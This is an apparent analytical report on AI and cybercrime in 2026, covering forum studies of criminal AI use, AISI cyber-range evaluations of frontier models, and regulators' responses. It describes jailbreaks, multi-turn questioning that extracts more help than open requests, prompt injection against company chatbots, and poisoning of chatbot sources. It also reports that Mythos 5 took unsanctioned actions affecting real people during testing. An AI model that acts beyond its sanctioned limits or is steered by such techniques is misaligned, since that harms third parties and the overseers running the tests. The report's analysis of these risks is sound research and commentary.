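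The scenario with the least change is "vibercrime", a name the authors chose because it is "faintly ridiculous". In it, skilled criminals program somewhat faster, some beginners produce fragile software that they don't understand, and the business otherwise stays the same. The authors compared their scenarios with what forum members were saying up to the end of 2025 and concluded that even "vibercrime" might overstate the change.

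### How the researchers read the forums

The posts came from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. The researchers studied only part of this archive, although the University of Strathclyde announced the study as an analysis of 100 million posts. They searched it for words such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding", and kept whole threads, meaning a first post and all its replies. This gave them 808,526 threads. They then dropped those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895, running to 10 December 2025. Many of these had little to do with AI, since the search terms included everyday words like "model" and "prompt".

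A program then sorted the threads into 122 topics by the similarity of their text. Eleven were about AI, and the authors never counted more than 100 threads a month in them. The sorting was rough. In a test on six boards devoted to AI, the program couldn't place 43.7% of the threads in any topic.

Most of the findings come from reading forum discussions. Two researchers closely read 3,203 threads: 300 from a random sample spread over time and forums, 300 from a sample spread over the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

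The researchers acknowledge that the language model was the weakest part of their design. They asked it to label each thread, for example as one in which somebody said vibe coding had helped them overcome a barrier. The results looked acceptable in a trial on 100 threads, but fewer than five of those threads carried the labels that mattered most. On the full set, about 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but the detailed labels were almost always wrong. The researchers discarded the labels and kept the threads to read.

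The selection was also skewed. The model had found long conversations about vibe coding because the researchers had asked for them, and they say that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. The two other samples included much more common uses of AI that the model had missed entirely. Much of the evidence about what is typical therefore comes from 600 threads, less than a fifth of the total, and from one researcher's wider reading. The study shows what kinds of use the researchers kept finding, but it doesn't measure how many criminals use AI.

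### Dark AI

Until late 2024, developers regularly advertised new dark AI products on the main forums, and the press and security companies wrote about them at length. Forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Some posted conversations to show that these products would discuss illegal subjects, though usually in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of anyone using them successfully, either to learn hacking or to build a working tool.

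Some sellers seem to have agreed. When one much-publicised product left the market, people who said they were its developers complained about the press coverage and wrote that the product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", built on a model anyone could download.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different data in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They read 163 threads from 21 forums, posted between January and July 2025 and collected by the security company Flare Systems. Members discussed 27 criminal AI products in 50 of the threads, but only six products came up more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams, or as ordinary models with a jailbreak. They also worried that a seller could build in a back door and take whatever the buyer had stolen. Because criminals can't complain to a regulator about a bad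 product, a market full of fakes deters buyers who might have paid for a good one.

Hughes and colleagues think the products interested people who never used them partly because talking about dark AI is a way of belonging. New members join forums for the company of other hackers as well as for instruction, and many of them dislike the idea of learning from a chatbot. If that is right, even an AI tutor that taught hacking very well would bring in fewer new criminals than you might expect.

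### Coding assistants help people who can already code

Forum members found the ordinary chatbots more useful. One had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these successes came from legitimate jobs or hobbies, and from people who already knew some programming. Members repeatedly said that users need to know what to ask for and be able to tell which part of the result is broken.

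Attempts to write malicious software went less well. After one member posted a guide to disguising a malicious program with an AI model's help, another joked that a security analyst facing such opponents would need to work only an hour a day. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, though Mythos Preview was discovering thousands a few months later. For hacking itself, members still relied on ready-made scripts.

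Some cybercriminals feared that AI would dull their skills. One warned that this happened very quickly, but said vibe coding was viable for people who only wanted to make scam software and didn't care about its quality. Quite a lot of cybercrime is probably of this kind.

Dupont and colleagues found the same doubts among people with more expertise. They judged that participants in 31.9% of their threads had a high level of technical knowledge of AI. A member of the forum Dread wrote that AI had made scripts and phishing emails a little easier to produce, but that good malware still required advanced knowledge. They also wondered whether this view was just a way of defending their own job.

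### Guardrails

The researchers were a little surprised to find themselves defending the AI companies' guardrails in a paper they describe as critical. Early on, forum members shared jailbreaks freely. From late 2024, they complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where the maker can't update the restrictions. These models were slower and weaker, and needed expensive equipment.

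A jailbreak that works for a week may be enough for a single crime, but it is a poor basis for a business, because the owner has to keep finding new ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that such obstacles can keep an abuse from growing even when a determined person can get round them. They suggest tracking the prices that criminals charge for forbidden AI images, since a rising price would suggest that guardrails were working.

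Laboratory tests partly support this. AISI found that 88.5% of the answers it got from text models were of little practical use for fraud. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing guardrails. But *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), the paper on this research, also reports that a series of innocent-looking questions got more help than an openly criminal request or a jailbreak. This fits Collier's remark that many criminals don't need to jailbreak Claude.

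### Spam, romance fraud and harassment

Hughes and colleagues found the largest use of AI in get-rich-quick schemes that earn very little per attempt and so depend on volume.

In a typical scheme, someone fills websites with articles, pushes them up Google's rankings and collects the advertising money. From 2024, forum members complained that they were earning less from this, because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, and Google had begun to put AI summaries above its results. They responded by using AI to produce even more pages. This still took considerable work, because Google ranks pages lower if they look automatically generated, so members had to rewrite the text or mix it with their own. Others generated and sold e-books. These schemes often earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

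Romance fraud also relied on automation long before ChatGPT, with packs of ready-made photographs, videos and messages. Some fraudsters now use AI to talk to more victims at once, and others use it to deceive fewer victims more convincingly. One described answering messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making a live video call with a fake face. But forum members said that AI has also made the fraud harder, because some potential victims now prefer to talk to chatbots and the rest have become suspicious. A few advised charging more for conversation with a real person.

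Forum members were also trying to influence what chatbots tell other users. They have long run fake accounts on Reddit, which chatbots draw on for their answers. One member claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on one subject, though this hadn't yet brought in any visitors.

The nastiest use was harassment. In 2023, one seller offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each, with a discount for bulk orders. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime, and think the large platforms need regulation as well as guardrails. Dupont and colleagues excluded AI pornography from their study because it seemed peripheral to their question, so their results leave out one of the most harmful uses.

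AI comes up less often in discussions of bank and card fraud. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, dated from 2018 to January 2026. They found that 1,102 (0.30%) contained one of the study's AI terms. Of those, 682 were in the hacking community, three were in the community for attacks on banks, and five were in the one for money laundering.

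Those counts are probably too low, because the researchers searched for products and technical terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake" but not for the plain word "AI". They also count mentions rather than use. Still, monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release but remained a tiny part of the conversation. The paper's abstract says that fraudsters are "rapidly but unevenly" absorbing AI, though "unevenly" fits its data better than "rapidly".

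### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their study by seven months, to 10 July 2026, and the total rose by about 77,000 threads to 175,290. AI may have become a much more common subject, although a new search could also have picked up older threads that the first one missed.

The main change was that forum members widely adopted Claude for vibe coding from January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They used it for the general software an illegal business needs, and seldom for anything specific to hacking. Beginners complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful. Those who could were building up software they found hard to maintain.

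Many of them couldn't make money from it either. People announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that nobody was buying. Prices for programming work fell as more people became able to do it, and some members were supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Trade in AI services was growing, such as removing the watermarks that the big companies' models add to images, and more swindlers were selling fake access to Claude.

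Before 2026, the researchers had found almost no discussion of using agents to run a criminal business. In 2026, some members were using them for maintenance and other dull tasks, and to control bots. This is a small step towards the Stand-Alone Complex, but a long way from a gang in a box. The researchers say there was "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" on the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026.

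The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for the earlier years. Of the 575 threads the researchers read closely, the language model had selected 548. So no more than 27 came only from the other two samples, which had been important for correcting the model's bias the first time. A sample chosen this way was bound to contain a lot of vibe coding. But the number of threads mentioning Claude, which didn't depend on the model's selection, also rose sharply in early 2026. The adoption of Claude therefore seems well established. The absence of new hacking methods is less certain, because a small and skewed sample could easily miss something rare.

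### "Don't panic", and a warning to companies

The authors sum up their advice to industry, police and policymakers as "don't panic", but they still want AI companies to keep strengthening their guardrails. They also worry that job losses in the software industry may push skilled programmers into crime. By 2026 they thought this might turn out to be AI's biggest effect on cybercrime. It would also partly undermine Collier's reassurance, since these programmers would bring the skills that most forum members lack.

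The University of Edinburgh's press release, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, puts this slightly more cautiously, as "don't panic yet". It says the more immediate risk is that businesses and ordinary people are taking up AI products with weak security. Thomas, the study's third author, said much the same in Strathclyde's announcement.

A company's own use of AI can create openings for criminals who aren't good at AI themselves. A visitor to its website may find a message that makes the chatbot reveal data or provide free services. If the company has connected an AI system to its internal records, an intruder may be able to use that system to reach information they couldn't otherwise access. And if its staff have vibe coded a website without checking the result, the site may contain flaws that an unskilled attacker can exploit.

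However, this warning doesn't come from the forum data. Hughes and colleagues found no discussion of practical attacks on companies' AI systems, apart from some minor talk about badly made vibe-coded websites. They expect such crimes to emerge once businesses use agents more widely. This forecast is plausible, because criminals have generally followed legitimate industry, but it is odd to present it as the more immediate risk when they found so little sign of it in the same forums.

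### What people on forums don't say

The study covers forums that anyone can join. It acknowledges that people who use invitation-only groups or talk only in private may behave differently, and that some documented attacks by gangs and states have involved AI.

Dupont and colleagues can fill part of this gap, because their 21 forums include Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which admit members only by invitation or after careful vetting. Almost a third of their threads came from XSS. They still concluded that criminals' use of AI was at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, but they found more ambition than Hughes and colleagues did. Members discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised, and one seller advertised an AI caller that would phone victims and persuade them to reveal their security codes. Exploit's members successfully lobbied for a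 separate AI section, one of them complaining that they were "lagging behind". An advertisement doesn't prove that a product works, but these ideas are closer to the Stand-Alone Complex than anything in the open forums.

Hughes and colleagues accept that somebody may have found a powerful use for AI and kept quiet about it. But they argue that cybercriminals normally sell their discoveries, so guides, tools and services would have started to appear on the forums. Sellers would also have good reason to boast about using AI, because it is so fashionable.

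This argument works well for methods that many people can use, because sellers gain by advertising them. It is weaker for methods that lose their value once others know about them, such as a way of finding zero-days. Dupont and colleagues warn that forum members may hold back their most valuable knowledge, and that some posters are undercover security analysts.

A decline in discussion is also ambiguous. The number of threads about writing articles with AI fell steadily after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods had begun to work and people no longer needed to discuss them. Discussion of dark AI declined too, but they treat that as a sign of failure because members had reported disappointment with it, whereas they had reported success with articles. The amount of talk about a technique is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone is using it.

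Even the extended study provides little evidence about models like Mythos. It covers the three months after Anthropic's announcement, when forum members still had no access to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Schneier on Security described as comparable, was on general sale by May, but two months is very little time for a new criminal practice to develop and appear on a forum. The study therefore does not show whether a model that does the skilled work itself would help unskilled criminals.

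The authors also go beyond their evidence when they call scenarios in which an AI system breaks loose and seizes critical infrastructure "effectively science fiction". Forum posts can show how criminals use AI, but they don't help in judging what an advanced system might do on its own.

### CETaS's own report of March 2025

*AI and Serious Online Crime*, published by Babuta's centre, CETaS, in 2025, gave a less reassuring account. It described criminals' use of AI as still at an early stage, but reported "widespread evidence" that AI-enabled crime was accelerating substantially, most clearly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. Criminals gained mainly by automating their work and doing more of it.

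The researchers spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Joe Burton, the lead author, said that AI-enabled crime was already causing serious harm and large financial losses. Their report recommended a new AI Crime Taskforce in the National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's fight against organised crime. The researchers were particularly concerned about criminals' use of new Chinese open-weight models with fewer guardrails, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025).

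CETaS also helped run a workshop that month, and *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* lists some of the cases its participants discussed. Criminals had impersonated people on video to get bank transfers, used multilingual chatbots to manage several romance scam victims at once, and adapted image models to produce child abuse material. Some of the frauds involved tens of millions of pounds.

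Much of the apparent conflict with the forum study arises because the two accounts cover different people and crimes. Police and banks see the cases that do damage, including those by professional gangs that don't need to ask for advice on an open forum. Hughes and colleagues studied a large number of criminals, most of them small-time. They found almost no discussion of successful video or voice fraud against businesses, and suggest that more professional groups are behind it. They cite the CETaS report for evidence on scams and administrative automation. The two accounts also agree that open-weight models are easier to abuse.

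"Acceleration" is also compatible with "no major disruption". If AI plays a part in 1% of frauds one year and 4% the next, its share has quadrupled, but 96% of frauds still don't involve it. American figures suggest that the share is still fairly small. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is roughly a twentieth of the $16.6 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. The true share is uncertain because many victims can't tell whether a fraudster used AI.

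Researchers still disagree about how much difference AI makes to cybercriminals. CETaS said that AI tools were becoming effective "partners" to criminal groups, but Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that the tools were making a significant difference, even among people who used them. Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. Officers who investigate AI crime see a lot of it, and interviews can't establish how common it is. Researchers who study forums encounter many people who talk about crime but may never commit much of it.

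The forum evidence on hacking is stronger than CETaS's, because it comes from the people who would be doing it, while CETaS's main examples were of other crimes. CETaS's concern about AI seems justified for fraud and sexual abuse. Dupont also told Help Net Security, in *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, that he expects scams to benefit from AI sooner than malicious software will. The rewards of scams are easier to reach, and individuals have much less protection than companies.

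Better counts would help settle the question. Dupont suggests measuring what share of the criminal products on sale claim to use AI, since sellers have no reason to hide it, though he adds that these claims don't show that criminals have adopted it. The taskforce that CETaS proposed would keep a central database of the AI tools that criminals misuse, which could include cases from closed gangs that open forums don't reveal.

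## What did the AI Security Institute's tests show, and what did they leave out?

In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over a small simulated company network without human help, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, and nobody was defending the network. In December, AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed attempt, again with no security team responding. These results support Beaumont's warning about what these systems can do, but they don't show whether a model can get past a security team that is trying to stop it.

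### Capture-the-flag tasks

AISI began testing AI models' hacking ability in 2023 by asking chatbots questions. It later moved to capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. This makes the marking objective, because a model can't earn the flag just by writing convincingly about hacking.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks test skills such as finding flaws in web applications, breaking weak cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the hardest level, "expert". No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025.

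That is a high score, but each task tests one skill on a small, self-contained system. A real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines, remember what has already worked and recover from mistakes, so a model could be good at every skill and still lose track partway through an attack.

### The Last Ones

AISI built its cyber ranges to test the whole sequence. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, with flaws arranged so that each successful step makes the next one possible. Staff give the model access to the network and a goal, then leave it to work out the steps. They can then count how many attempts reach the goal and how far the others get.

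The 32-step attack that Beaumont described to the showcase took place on a range called "The Last Ones". Long attacks like this are difficult because errors accumulate. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry, it will complete all 32 steps in only about 3% of attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times). At 96% per step, it will finish 27% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore make a model much more likely to finish. The real range is easier to complete than this calculation suggests because a model can retry steps, and some steps are harder than others.

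Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven failures. That is only slightly above Opus 4.6's average, so most of the improvement came from the complete runs.

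Ten attempts is also a small sample. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. One success is enough to support Beaumont's statement that a model had carried out the attack, but AISI's figures are much weaker evidence of how reliably it could do so again.

### No defenders and no alarms

The ranges lacked active defenders and many of the defensive tools that companies use. AISI also didn't penalise the model for actions that would have triggered a security alert. In a company with a good security team, a careless intruder may set off an alarm within the first hour, and someone may then disconnect the affected machine or cancel a stolen password. On The Last Ones, the model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

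AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Beaumont's remarks, as Computer Weekly printed them, don't include this qualification. The narrower claim is still worrying, because the hospitals and government departments that concerned Attridge may be more like AISI's test range than a large bank is.

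The tests also leave out unskilled users. AISI's specialists gave the model instructions and access to the network, and they knew what a successful attack would look like. One of Collier's forum members might still have to choose a target, get the model onto the network and make money from the result.

### Why the scores were still rising

AISI limited each attempt on the range to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. More tokens let a model examine more of the network, test more ideas and go back when one fails. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as its runs approached the limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a higher one. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had also averaged about 22 steps by 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

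The model succeeded three times in ten with a fixed amount of computing, and an attacker who paid for more could expect to do better. An attacker could also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Whether an attacker gets five attempts depends on the defenders. On a network that nobody watches, an attacker can fail and try again, losing only the computing time, but a security team may notice the first failure and close the route. AISI's figures are therefore probably too low for neglected networks and could be far too high for well-guarded ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

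### GPT-5.5 and a stronger Mythos

GPT-5.5, the second model Beaumont mentioned, completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to dig.watch, though AISI later gave the figure as three. It scored 71.4% on the expert capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The Mythos figure is a little below the 73% that AISI had reported in April, perhaps because AISI had changed the set of tasks. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to show which was better.

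GPT-5.5 was on general sale, so only OpenAI's safeguards limited its users' access to this level of ability, and they were not very strong. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that tries to break AI models' safeguards, told the New York Times in May, in an article reprinted in The Star, that his team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Hacking tips are much less than a complete attack, and AISI reports such findings to the companies so they can fix the problem.

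AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so the result didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Anthropic had released this newer checkpoint to Glasswing's members, so AISI's widely cited April results had understated what the model in use could do.

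### How quickly is the ability growing?

AISI measures the pace with what it calls a time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each of its narrow tasks, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the horizon was 16 minutes. A horizon of *H* that doubles every *d* months will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

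In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time was eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year, and at the faster rate to about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends, and AISI said in May that it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

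These estimates rest on little evidence at the upper end. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI allowed it just 2.5 million tokens per task, so the test cannot measure how much further its ability extends.

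The overall trend is better supported than the exact figure. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Separate data on software engineering from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. A person can doubt the exact figure and still conclude that a defence plan based on last year's models is out of date.

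Open-weight models are also catching up with the leading companies' closed models. When AISI compared the two that summer, the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.2, released in June. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges, which put it four to seven months behind the leaders. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though it could have taken longer because Mythos was such a large jump.

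### Was Mythos overhyped?

Like Schneier, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, suspected Anthropic of seeking publicity. He called the reaction to Mythos "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the dispute depends on how Mythos compares with earlier models. If those models could do most of the same things, Anthropic had little reason to restrict this one.

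In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, which much of the earlier argument had not done, and reaches a different conclusion on each.

The evidence on exploiting flaws favours Anthropic. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index to compare models tested on different sets. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend that models had followed since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored two or three months ahead. The 90% confidence intervals are three to 13 months for Mythos and one to five for GPT-5.5, so Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 might be smaller than it looks.

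The index isn't fully independent of the claims it tests because it includes AISI's own results and a benchmark that Anthropic designed and ran. But much of the improvement also came from two newer outside benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which use real flaws in widely used software.

Epoch also explains why many people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Some of the early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so they couldn't show which model was better.

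The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch tracked, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A more capable model may not explain the whole rise, because Glasswing's members also had Anthropic's credits to spend. Companies that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws even with an unchanged model. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and the same code.

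Curl comes closest to such a comparison, since its maintainers had already scanned the code with several other AI tools. Mythos found only one vulnerability in curl, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is a single project, and one of the most thoroughly checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Results from the company Aisle with small models also suggest that Mythos was less exceptional at this task, but they concern flaws that Anthropic had already made public, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program.

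Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from producing fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. The claim about false alarms is plausible, because a model that can build a working exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. The claim about seriousness looks weaker, because reviewers of the open-source reports often disagreed with the model's severity ratings, though Mythos Preview may still have judged severity better than older models did.

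The sceptics were therefore partly right about finding flaws and mostly wrong about exploiting them. Exploitation had worried Anthropic's researchers most, so the evidence supports their main reason for holding the model back. It gives less support to the idea that Mythos stayed far ahead of other models for long. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better on security tests, but OpenAI's next models improved a great deal.

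### Zero Energy

By the autumn, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were too easy for the best models. AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

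AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and no deliberate route to the goal. To succeed, the model had to find a route that the designers and their expert reviewers had not intended to leave, whereas the designers of The Last Ones knew that range could be solved.

AISI tested three OpenAI models:

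| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a test and passing it are different jobs. AISI gave no figure for how long human attackers would need, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with them.

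The change was still strikingly fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every run it completed. AISI acknowledges that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

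On its ranges, AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments and build their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known methods. This weakens one reassuring interpretation of the April results, that a model could succeed only by following a route somebody had laid out for it.

Another evaluation found a similar jump. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. The model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

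OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level in its safety framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AISI said its results supported the rating.

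Some of the gaps from April remain. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage in a working company. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. These differences could make an attack harder, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search.

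AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a protected network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. OpenAI tightened those safeguards before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and reserved a less restricted version for approved security users. AISI was right to remove the safeguards to test what the model can do, because someone may find a way round them or steal the model. But they matter a great deal when estimating how many attacks will follow.

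AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes the models can probably do more than the test revealed. The NCSC took the result seriously enough to publish a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it says that the progress of the leading models changes the risks for all organisations. That conclusion is reasonable even without a test against live defenders, since many organisations don't have a security team on duty at night.

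### Which models can AISI test?

AISI can test a model only if the company that made it agrees, and companies don't tell AISI's researchers how they trained their models. This arrangement worked well for Mythos Preview, but it became less dependable in September.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, according to a Financial Times story cited by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The British government said only that AISI continued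 to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

The American government had already shown that it could cut off foreign access. In June, it temporarily banned Anthropic from exporting Mythos 5, the model's immediate predecessor, because it was concerned that users could get round the guardrails. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

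AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after disclosing in August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the incident. By 1 October, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

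The institute kept some access. It tested GPT-6 Astra around its release in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before launch. But all three models in its Zero Energy results came from OpenAI. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models on the range. Until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare Anthropic's latest models with OpenAI's, or to see how far Mythos has advanced since the version Beaumont's staff tested in the spring.

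## What did the more alarmed commentary say, and where did it differ?

Between April and June 2026, ministers, financial regulators and security agencies warned that AI would let attackers find and exploit flaws faster than many organisations could patch them. Most agreed with Babuta that the same models could help defenders, though several expected trouble first. They disagreed more directly with Collier, who had found that most forum criminals still lacked the skill to use AI for crime. British ministers wrote that AI was starting to do work that had required rare expertise. Hardly any of the warnings included a number or a date, and nearly all included advice that security agencies had been repeating for years.

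### Banks and their regulators

The American financial authorities acted first. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to a meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later, citing anonymous sources. They said Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about possible future risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. All the banks were large enough to affect the stability of the financial system. But the summons was a little less dramatic than it sounded, because nobody in the article predicted a particular attack and many of the executives were already in town for another event.

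Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, gave a more vivid warning on 14 April, when he told an audience at Columbia University in New York that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He presented this as a possibility and mainly asked regulators to find out quickly whether it was true. He also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that he chairs, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. The company agreed, according to the law firm CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

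Eight days after Bailey's speech, a group of British financial institutions convened by the Bank announced that the industry was "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). They were judging their own readiness, so this isn't very strong evidence.

The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, took a sterner view in a joint statement on 15 May. They wrote that the leading AI models could already do more than a skilled human practitioner, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They said firms that had spent too little on basic security would probably become "progressively more exposed" as the models improved, but did not say how soon.

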